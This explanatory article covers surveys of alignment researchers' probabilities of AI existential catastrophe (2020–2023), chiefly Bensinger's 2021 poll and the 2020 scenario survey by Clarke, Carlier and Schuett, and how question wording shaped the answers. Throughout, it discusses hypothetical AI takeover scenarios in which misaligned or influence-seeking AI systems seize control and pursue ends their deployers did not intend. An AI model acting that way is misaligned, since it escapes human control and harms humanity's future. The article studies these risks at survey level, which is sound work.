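# Probabilities of AI existential catastrophe elicited from alignment researchers, 2020–2023

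## What was being estimated, and who was asked

AI alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that pursue the ends their designers and users intend. Many enter the field because they think failure could be disastrous for humanity. Between 2020 and 2023, colleagues asked them several times, mostly through informal polls and questionnaires, how probable such a disaster is. Their answers ranged from a small fraction of one percent to above 95%. People in the field often call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

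A spread that wide can come from real disagreement about how AI will develop or from people answering different questions that go by the same name, so it helps to define the event first.

### The event

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth.

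The definition of existential catastrophe includes some outcomes that humanity survives, though many people think only of extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes several such outcomes. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently, and most people who live afterwards have bad lives.

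Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so people fear premature extinction. Greaves argues that even this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other beings, including AIs, replaced humans and had the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. Two respondents could therefore agree on every fact about the coming century and still give different probabilities, because one would welcome AI successors and the other would consider being replaced by them a catastrophe.

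It is also hard to tell whether a loss is permanent. Suppose a dictatorship seized the world with the help of AI. Greaves points out that if the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, nobody living just after the seizure could be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might yet fall. Greaves prefers to define the event by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An observer could at least try to apply that test at the time.

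In conversation, people often use other terms in place of "existential catastrophe". In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in control of the world and humans cannot take control back. Researchers mostly worry that this would happen through misalignment, in which AI systems pursue ends that their designers or users did not intend. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do the damage, for instance to design a weapon or to entrench a dictatorship. In a war scenario, people fight one another, and AI provokes the war or makes it much worse. A question about misalignment leaves out misuse and war, because in those cases the AI may work exactly as its owners wish.

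An invented respondent, Ana, shows how much hangs on the choice of term. Ana gives a 24% chance to an AI takeover and divides it evenly. In 8% everyone dies, in 8% people live on in a permanently impoverished world, and in 8% the AI rulers treat people well and the future goes fine. Ana adds 3% for an AI-driven war that ruins civilisation for good and 3% for misuse that does the same, with one percentage point of extinction inside each. If none of these outcomes overlap, Ana's probabilities are:

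- 24% for AI takeover
- 22% for existential catastrophe from any AI cause
- 16% for existential catastrophe through takeover
- 10% for human extinction

Ana has held one view throughout, and a journalist could print any of the four figures as Ana's estimate of "the risk from AI". (A deadline, such as 2070 or 2100, would change all of them again.)

### The kind of probability

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024), a chapter that first appeared in 2020, describes two common ways to understand a probability. On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something has happened. That works tolerably for asteroid impacts, which leave a record, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. On the subjective or Bayesian account, a probability is a level of belief. Someone who gives 10% finds the event about as likely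 as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

Every estimate from an alignment researcher is subjective. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify an existential hazard and found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. All the sources on AI were in that group.

A subjective probability should still be backed by reasons. A person starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence by Bayes' rule, and should be able to justify both steps. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. One started at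 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, about 3%. The other started at 50% and moves to 75%. Both updated correctly, but they are still about 72 points apart. In most sciences, further evidence gradually outweighs the prior. Beard and colleagues warn that evidence in this field is so sparse that priors carry disproportionate weight.

Training can correct one weakness of such estimates, poor calibration. A few hours can teach most people to be calibrated, so that things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Few of the people who have published estimates of existential risk report having had this training.

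A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened, or P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Ana's probability of extinction given a takeover is 8% divided by 24%, or one third. Given an AI existential catastrophe, her probability that takeover caused it is 16% divided by 22%, or about 73%. A colleague whose probabilities were one tenth as high, 1.6% for catastrophe through takeover and 2.2% overall, would also give 73%. Readers therefore cannot infer a person's total, meaning their overall probability of an AI existential catastrophe, from which scenario that person considers most likely.

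Any estimate of the total risk also depends on an assumption about what people will do. The same person will give a lower figure if they expect governments and companies to work hard on the problem than if they are told to imagine that nobody tries. Beard and colleagues generally interpret risk estimates as based on the assumption that people will keep up roughly their present efforts.

### Averages of skewed answers

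Poll organisers usually report a mean, a median or both. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If nine people answer 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 and 90 percent, the median is 10% and the mean is 24%. When most answers are low, a few high ones pull the mean up, because no answer can fall below zero to offset them.

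The median and mean can differ widely. In July 2019, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, according to a spreadsheet of published estimates by Aird (2020). Both are legitimate summaries. The median is a typical respondent's view, while the mean is the probability someone should hold after deciding to trust one respondent picked at random, without knowing which. Neither changes much if the lowest of nine answers drops from 1% to 0.01%, although that respondent now considers the outcome a hundred times less likely.

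As Beard and colleagues point out, combining a group's median estimates for separate questions can also produce a total that hardly anyone in the group believes. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the chance that it would then kill everyone. One gives 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 50% and 50%. The median is 50% on both questions, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

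### The respondents

Because no degree or licence identified alignment researchers in 2020–2023, survey organisers mostly relied on employers. They wrote to a few organizations and looked for people there who studied the long-term risks of AI. The term "alignment researcher" loosely covered both technical researchers, who try to make AI systems safe, and strategy or governance researchers, who study what companies and governments should do.

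- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for mathematical work on aligning highly capable AI.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a multidisciplinary group at Oxford University, which Bostrom founded in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024 after what the Future of Humanity Institute calls administrative headwinds within the university's Faculty of Philosophy.
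- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.
- OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT.
- DeepMind was Google's London-based AI laboratory. In April 2023 Google combined it with the company's other main AI group, the Brain team, as Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merged unit's new name the same day.
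- Open Philanthropy was a major funder of alignment research that also employed researchers of its own. It grew out of a partnership between a charity evaluator and a foundation, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), the evaluator in question. In November 2025 it took the name under which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change.

Alignment researchers are a small, self-selected group, since someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to build a career on it. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the respondents to the August 2020 survey were already concerned that AI might be dangerous. Surveys of AI researchers at large reach a different population. For example, the 2,778 people in the poll discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* qualified by presenting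 or publishing at leading conferences and journals.

The answers from this small group are also not independent. Aird cautions that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked with one another at length. Answers from a few connected offices therefore provide less information than the same number of answers from strangers.

### The demand for numbers

People wanted numbers mainly because they had decisions to make. A donor with a fixed sum has to choose between, say, AI and engineered pandemics, and hearing that both are "plausible" doesn't help much. Michael Aird, who compiled the spreadsheet while working with the research group Convergence Analysis, made this case in a forum post, *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020). Aird argued that even rough estimates are probably better than nothing, or than words like "plausible", but also listed reasons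 to distrust them, including that many are quick guesses and that it is often hard to tell what the estimator was estimating.

Some people in the field also thought the published figures misrepresented what specialists believed. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled a 2017 guess, based on private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of value because the field failed to solve a technical safety problem. The obvious way to check this guess was to ask the researchers.

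Until 2020 much of the discussion relied on one set of figures, collected from participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks that FHI held in Oxford in July 2008. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* notice describes scholars from many disciplines and a programme that included nuclear terrorism, comets, pandemics and nanotechnology, so it was not an AI meeting. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire in which participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI and 19% for human extinction from all causes.

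Participants also estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people, with a median of 10%, and at least a billion, with a median of 5%, the same as for extinction. For wars, the medians were 98% for at least a million deaths, 30% for at least a billion and 4% for extinction. Dividing one median by another does not give an exact conditional probability, for the reason given above, but the pattern suggests that participants pictured wars of all sizes and saw an AI disaster as close to all or nothing, since one that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. The questionnaire measured AI disasters only in deaths, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless would not have counted.

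Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected bias from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind. Their report doesn't give the number of participants, but MichaelA found a figure of 13 in the online appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. If that is right, the median is at best the seventh of thirteen answers, a single conference attendee's guess. MichaelA nevertheless thought most readers of the post had probably seen estimates from this survey, and believed the estimates had contributed to MichaelA's own change of career.

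From August 2020, organisers put the question to people who worked on AI risk. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on the subject, and its reviewers gave their own probabilities.

| Elicitation | Date | Respondents | Event asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI and, assuming one happens, which scenario causes it |
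| Poll of people working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been, (1) because humanity does too little technical safety research, (2) because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended |
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report | From 2021 | 12 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI systems that seek power |

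## Wording the event: the poll of May 2021

Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on 28 April 2021 and put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Two days later Rob Bensinger objected that being about 95% sure no such catastrophe would happen seemed far too confident, and he brought up the 2017 guess about what safety researchers believed. Another commenter offered to bet against the guess once they had agreed on who counted as a safety researcher. Bensinger decided to ask the researchers. The poll opened on 3 May, and he published *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) on 1 June.

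Bensinger sent the form directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed it on to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before. The total of about 117 recipients is rough because CHAI's contact gave a number from memory and FHI's chose to share the form widely. OpenAI's contact posted it in a chat channel of 85 people, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many people fitted it.

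The poll closed on 26 May, although some people received it only on the 17th. Forty-four people replied, about 38% of recipients. Respondents could leave out their employer, and 17 did. Nobody named DeepMind, so either no one there replied or those who did were among the 17.

### The two questions

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", but each named a different cause. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in one (the research question) and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the other (the intent question). Neither question gave a date by which this had to happen.

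In the intent question, the word "deploying" only specifies whose wishes matter, though it is easy to misread the question as being about reckless decisions to deploy AI. If a dictator deploys an obedient AI and uses it to rule forever, the decision is terrible, but the case falls outside the question because the AI did what its deployer wanted. The question does cover a careful company that deploys a system after every test it can think of, only for the system to pursue something else and ruin the future.

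The research question needed a standard of comparison for "not enough", because after any disaster someone could say that more research would have helped. Bensinger therefore asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world that is the same except for a huge effort on technical safety. In Bensinger's example, people learn to copy human minds into software, and ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, work on the problem for what the copied minds experience as 200 years, or two million researcher-years in total. They do this well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Bensinger explicitly ruled out a more demanding comparison, with a world where God hands humanity a perfect program.

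Bensinger had planned to ask only the research question. He added the intent question after Carl Shulman, another researcher, proposed something like it, because some people might expect misalignment to ruin the future even after the two million researcher-years. They would give a low answer to the research question, and a reader who saw only that number would mistake them for optimists.

Crossing the two causes gives four kinds of bad future:

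| What ruins the future | Research question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: misalignment that the huge research effort would have prevented | counts | counts |
| *b*: misalignment that would have happened anyway | does not count | counts |
| *c*: another harm that the research effort would have prevented | counts | does not count |
| *d*: another harm that would have happened anyway | does not count | does not count |

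A respondent who read the questions as Bensinger meant them would answer *a* + *c* to the research question and *a* + *b* to the intent question. Subtracting the research answer from the intent answer gives *b* − *c*. A large positive difference means the respondent expects a lot of misalignment that research alone would not stop. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, since *b* and *c* could both be tiny or both be large.

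It also follows that neither answer is a total, because each question leaves out two of the four kinds.

### The answers

The mean answer was about 30% to the research question and about 40% to the intent question. The medians were 20% and 30%. If all respondents read the questions as intended, the difference between the means implies that they put, on average, about ten percentage points more on *b* than on *c*.

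Individual answers varied widely. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% to the research question and 96% to the other. The first respondent added that their low figures did not come from doubt about AGI, which they thought humans had about a 94% chance of achieving. Their estimate conditional on AGI is still about 2% (2% divided by 94%), so they expected AGI to be achieved and to go well.

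Many respondents said their numbers were unstable or might change with more thought. One refused to give single numbers and answered 10–50% and 10–90%. Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on alignment research and had advised on the wording, called the figures "ridiculously non-robust" and asked people not to cite the poll as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom.

### Reading the gaps

Bensinger published respondents' comments alongside 19 of the answer pairs. The intent answer is higher in 12 of these pairs, the research answer is higher in five, and the two are equal in two. People who gave high probabilities commented more often, so the 19 are not a representative sample of the 44, but the comments are the best evidence of what respondents meant by their numbers.

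The widest gap is between one respondent's answers of 20% and 90%. On the scheme above, this respondent puts at least 70 percentage points on misalignment that the huge research effort would not prevent. In a comment that confirms this, the respondent said that humanity needs a major effort on a much broader set of things and that technical research is "necessary but not sufficient". Another respondent, who answered 20% and 50%, named deployment-related work as one of those things and took the research question to exclude it. A donor who saw only the 90% might conclude that the first respondent wanted more money for technical research, but the two answers together suggest that they expected such research to do little on its own.

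At 26% and 66%, a respondent gave three separate reasons for the gap:

- Someone solves alignment, but whoever builds the decisive AI system applies the solution badly or not at all.
- Aligned systems are always less capable, and competition pushes developers towards the unsafe ones.
- Alignment is impossible.

These three possibilities call for different responses. If developers ignore a known solution, regulation or persuasion could help. If safety always reduces capability, rivals would have to agree to hold back. If alignment is impossible, the only safe course is not to build such systems. The answers show that at least 40 of the 66 points lie among these possibilities, but not how the respondent divided them.

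Another respondent gave the first of these reasons almost word for word, that the people who build AGI might not follow the research. This respondent answered 10% and 12%, adding only two percentage points for that failure. The two respondents had the same worry but differed by a factor of about twenty in how much they added for it.

Two respondents both answered 30% to the intent question but differed on the research question because they imagined the research effort differently. One answered 15%, picturing ten thousand researchers who work for 200 years and then hand a blueprint to somebody else, who might not follow it. This respondent would have answered about 30% if the researchers built the AGI themselves, so roughly half of the misalignment risk came from the handover. The other answered 25%, reasoning that a civilisation willing to stop everything for such a project would also be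 willing to give up speed and efficiency in its AI systems, and that doing so would remove most of the risk. Bensinger had asked respondents to assume that nothing else about the world changed, but it is hard to imagine a society that funds two million researcher-years and is otherwise as hurried as ours.

Five of the published pairs have the higher number on the research question. The respondent who answered 73% and 70% gave some weight to existential risks from AI that are unrelated to alignment but have technical solutions. The respondent who answered 10% and 5% was thinking of coordination failures, and thought a truly massive research effort might fix those too, even if it had to work through technical AI research. They listed nuclear war, climate change and lasting authoritarian rule among the disasters it might prevent, all of which could happen without AI. For this person the research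 question partly measured how much good a very large team of brilliant people could do in general, so the 10% is not even a lower limit on their estimate of AI risk.

One respondent answered 98% and 96%, and gave a reason for the two-point gap that nobody else gave. The respondent saw a remote chance that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, far less than full alignment would have secured. The AI would then have done what its deployers intended, so this future would not count toward the intent question, but it would still be drastically worse than the future that more research could have produced.

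### Different readings of the same words

The gaps discussed so far reflect how respondents expected AI to develop, but others come from the wording of the questions. The clearest case is a respondent who answered 10% and 50%, much like the 20% and 50% above. They commented that humanity might need advanced AI to reach anything close to the best possible future. If nobody ever builds it, the future falls far short, in a sense because AI systems did not do what people wanted. The 50% included such futures. The respondent called these cases somewhat vacuous, since the problem is weak AI rather than misaligned AI, and thought their answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the intent question.

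That choice of reading accounts for 35 of the 50 points. It also shrinks the gap between the two answers from 40 points to five, so anyone who inferred from the raw numbers that this person saw little use in technical research would have been badly wrong.

One respondent answered 48% to the research question and 56% to the intent question, which they took to mean AI systems doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. They noted that the literal question is different, because deployers may have bad intentions and the world may be better off if the AI ignores them. Their answer to the literal question was 38%, below rather than above their research answer. Another respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, expected many deployers not to care what their systems did, but still counted universal death as unintended, reasoning that even a careless deployer expects something else. Without that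 assumption, their 96% might have been 85%.

It was also unclear which intentions should count. A respondent who answered 80% and 70% asked whether the deployers' wishes meant their present values or the values they would reach after reflection. Another, who answered 15% and 50%, included the possibility that human preferences have no stable core, in which case any AI could only shape people's wishes into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. The respondent admitted that this was hardly a central example of what the question was about.

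Respondents disagreed about whether the research question covered failures to apply what researchers had found. One respondent, who answered 10% on the research question and 12% on the intent question, excluded such failures, which is why their intent answer was higher. Another, at 68% and 63%, counted them, including cases where some people do enough research and others don't know about it or don't care. These two could expect the same behavior from developers and still differ on which question got the higher probability. A third, at 50% and 70%, ignored the ten thousand researchers and pictured alignment research going "much better" than it was at the time.

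The thought experiment directly changed some answers. Michael Aird tried the research question before the results came out. Aird first read it as asking whether too little technical research would be the main cause of the disaster, and gave 2.5%. After reading the note about the ten thousand researchers, Aird raised this to 4%, and complained that such a group would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical and switch to moral philosophy, political science and governance.

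A commenter on the results suggested that some of the highest answers might be conditional probabilities, given by people who had read the intent question as "if AI systems are misaligned, how likely is a drastic loss?" Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely but usually fatal would give a very large number on that reading and a small one on the question as asked. Another commenter replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did hold such a high estimate for the questions as asked. The comment attached to the answers of 98% and 96% is consistent with this reply, since it describes what the respondent expects to happen without making it conditional.

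### "Drastically less than it could have been"

Both questions used this phrase, so any confusion about it affected every answer. One respondent, who gave 20% to each, found it unclear whether the phrase meant only a ruined world or also included a future "far better than the present" that could have been drastically better still. They gave 20% as a compromise between the two readings, and said their probability would be lower if only ruin counted and higher if both outcomes did.

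Bensinger had avoided the bare term "existential risk" because many people hear it as extinction, and had borrowed from Bostrom's definition instead. That definition has no threshold either. In the forum discussion after the poll, Bensinger said that losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Another commenter replied by quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who applies the term only when very little of humanity's potential remains. Bensinger conceded that a number in the question would have been better, but said its absence might not matter much, because if AI failures almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value, thresholds of 50% and 80% cover the same events.

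Whether an AI takeover would make the future that much worse depends on what a respondent expects AI to do afterwards. The main example in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (Nesov, 2025) is a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System while AI systems take the rest of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. Many people would not call that doom, but it fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Nesov concludes that someone can consistently give 20% for "doom" and 90–98% for existential catastrophe.

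A commenter under Nesov's post thought this kind of outcome too unlikely to consider, because an AI that seizes most of the universe and also respects human boundaries would be "threading an incredibly fine needle". Nesov replied that AI systems would give up very little by leaving humanity alive but a great deal by leaving it the galaxies, so humanity could plausibly survive with almost nothing. How respondents interpret "drastically" in Bensinger's questions therefore largely determines their answers if they agree with Nesov, but matters little if they agree with the commenter.

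Specifying a percentage in the question would solve only part of this. Another commenter on Nesov's post said that they usually had in mind a loss of more than 99.999%, and did not want to count extremely good futures as catastrophes just because better ones were possible. But the Solar System is far less than 0.001% of four billion galaxies, so if value is proportional to resources, humanity confined to it has lost more than 99.999%, even if everyone lives well for a billion years. The question would have to specify how to measure value as well as how much must be lost. The same commenter suggested comparing the future with the present instead, and counting it as a failure if its total value was no more than a thousand times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024.

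### Bensinger's failed prediction

The poll was meant to test the guess that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10%. Among respondents who named one of those employers and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the research question. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. Bensinger called this "a far cry" from the prediction, attributed it partly to changes in the field since 2017, and accepted that it cast doubt on the original claim.

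Nineteen people is a small group, but chance alone is not a comfortable excuse. If 80% of the whole population had been above 10%, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. (It was not a random sample, of course. Bensinger also noted that respondents who had followed the forum argument might have been anchored by it, or might have leaned towards the high numbers they knew the poll's author believed in. Either effect would probably have helped the prediction.)

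The threshold matters more than the sample size here. People tend to give round numbers, and at least eight of the 44 respondents answered exactly 10% to the research question. Two of them were technical researchers at CHAI and FHI, who count against the prediction because it required more than 10%. If the test were "10% or more", at least 13 of the 19 (68%) would pass, including at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers (80%). The prediction failed as Bensinger had written it, but the technical researchers came much closer to it than the 67% figure suggests.

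The research question also differed slightly from Bensinger's 2017 claim that researchers would fail to solve a technical problem and that a permanent, drastic loss would follow. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible would agree with that claim but give a low answer to the research question, because no amount of research would help. The respondent who answered 26% and 66% had this possibility in mind, so the poll may somewhat understate support for the original claim.

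Two years later, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (Bensinger, 2023) reused the poll and reported that 91% of researchers had given a double-digit probability. The 58% and the 91% come from the same 44 replies. The 91% is for the intent question, includes answers of exactly 10%, and covers a different set of employers, without FHI but with Open Philanthropy and what became the AI company Anthropic. DeepMind is also on the list of employers, although no respondent had named it. A reader who saw the two figures separately could easily think that alarm had spread through the field between 2021 and 2023.

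### A better wording

Much of the confusion comes from asking people to judge a cause and a probability at once. The research question requires a respondent to imagine two worlds, estimate how each turns out, and report how often ours is drastically worse. An organiser could ask for the parts separately:

1. How likely is it that people will build AGI by 2100?
2. If they do, how likely is it that AI systems pursuing ends their deployers did not intend will permanently destroy at least 90% of the value the future could have had?
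3. Suppose that ten thousand researchers had first spent 200 years on the problem, and that developers were free to ignore their findings. How likely would the same loss be then?

Multiplying the first two answers gives the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI built by 2100. This excludes futures without AGI, the vacuous cases that moved one respondent's answer from 15% to 50%. Dividing the third answer by the second gives the share of the danger that would remain after the research, assuming the research would never itself cause a disaster. The third question also specifies whether failures to apply the research count, a point on which respondents had disagreed.

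A form like this would still need to specify whether "value" means resources or good lives, and whether deployers' intentions include what they would want after reflection. It would also need an example or two near the threshold, such as humanity keeping only the Solar System. One reader of the 2021 results suggested avoiding a threshold by asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to be lost. That would also make the answers easier to use in decisions, but a 30% expected loss could mean either a 30% chance of losing everything or a certainty of losing 30%.

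In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects that a bare probability leaves out how the risk depends on what people do, and that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". Yudkowsky would rather ask which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. The post recommends at least separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could be much too high as a forecast, and others would quote it as a forecast anyway. Bensinger's 2021 questions avoided that problem by asking people about the future they actually expected, but their answers mix beliefs about the technology with beliefs about how sensibly governments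 and companies will behave.

Each of these repairs makes the form longer. In 2023, Bensinger tried a more detailed chart of people's views on many separate points. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* calls it too complex to be useful except as a one-time survey that takes a fair amount of effort.

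## Choosing respondents and answer options: the survey of August 2020

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran a survey in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's poll, and published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), the following June. The median answer for an AI existential catastrophe of any kind was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's intent question alone, even though the 2020 question was broader.

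Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They invited independent researchers and staff at twelve organisations, four of which were also on Bensinger's list (MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy). They left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added several groups that work mainly on policy or on catastrophic risks in general, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

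### Five scenarios and "other"

The main purpose of the survey was to find out which kind of catastrophe researchers expected. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and give the probability that each of these scenarios was the cause:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world, and the future contains very little that humans value.
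- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once these systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, so that humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** humans fight a war that ends in existential catastrophe, and would not have done so without developments in AI.
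- **Misuse:** one or more people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The superintelligence scenario comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Clarke and colleagues later thought it was a mistake to use the title as a label, because the book describes many scenarios. The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios come from "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

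The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other". *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported that none of the named scenarios stood out as the most likely.

### Similar medians, different views

The respondents may have disagreed even though the averages were similar. If six people each gave 75% to a different one of the six options and 5% to each of the rest, every option would have a median of 5% and a mean of about 17%, even though each person strongly disagreed with the other five.

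The real respondents were less divided than that, but they still disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. The interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list, was between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For superintelligence it was 15 points, from 5% to 20%.

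Clarke and colleagues also calculated the average distance of the answers from the mean. The figures were between 9 and 18 points, compared with about 28 if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, and one of the organisers replied that the correlations were weak, so the respondents do not divide neatly into a few schools.

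Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die). The "other" option, which nobody had defined, had the highest median. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up.

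The list of options may have made the average probabilities more alike. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people who divide probability among listed events tend towards an equal split. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with the same probability for every event and then adjust too little. An equal split among six options gives each about 17%, and the means for the five named scenarios were all within two points of that.

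The same problem affects another headline result. Superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals are all forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave the three together 50%, which is also what an even split across the six options would give them. Clarke and colleagues took the 50% to mean that misalignment was still a prominent worry but far from the only one. If they had merged Christiano's two scenarios and split misuse into terrorism and dictatorship, an even split would have given misalignment a third. The answers varied too much for respondents to have simply split evenly, but the 50% is weak evidence of how they weighed misalignment against everything else.

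One reader used the results to compare fields of work and calculated that improving cooperation would be only about half as important as solving the hard part of alignment. An organiser replied that the scenarios overlap and that better cooperation would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. The share of risk attributed to a scenario is therefore a poor guide to how much good a field can do.

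The organisers had worried from the start about the overlap between scenarios. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (Clarke, 2021), published that October, describes about ten trial runs in which a tester filled in the form while thinking aloud on a call. One tester would ask for a change and the next would ask to reverse it, including on whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Several respondents later pointed out that the scenarios overlapped.

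Clarke's larger regret was asking for precise probabilities of vaguely defined things. Two respondents may read "existential catastrophe" differently, and the organisers will average their answers without noticing. Clarke recommends more open questions, or interviews, where the interviewer can check what the respondent means. A survey specialist replied that open questions tire people and that those who give up are not a random selection, so it may be better to run the interviews as a separate study. The organisers also did not register their analysis plan in advance, which Clarke considers a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of their conclusions.

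Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may not have become less worried about it, since they may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first. A scenario's conditional probability can also fall while its absolute probability stays the same. For example, someone who gives superintelligence 5% out of a total of 8% assigns it 63% of the risk. If they then add 4% for war, its share drops to 42%.

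### The totals

Clarke and colleagues also asked for totals. They left these out of their summary, but one of them posted the figures in the comments under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any time, with no further work by longtermists and their allies | 32% | 25% |

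*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports individual estimates ranging from 0.1% to 100%. On either average, respondents placed about half of the risk more than fifty years away, which suggests that many did not expect the decisive period to come soon.

The last row covers a world where people sympathetic to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), effective altruism or the rationalist community put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, and everything else stays the same. The median is 2.5 times as high in that world, and the mean is 1.4 times as high. Respondents, many of whom were estimating the value of their own careers, therefore thought that this work does a lot of good, though the size of the effect depends on which average is used.

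### Two surveys, two medians

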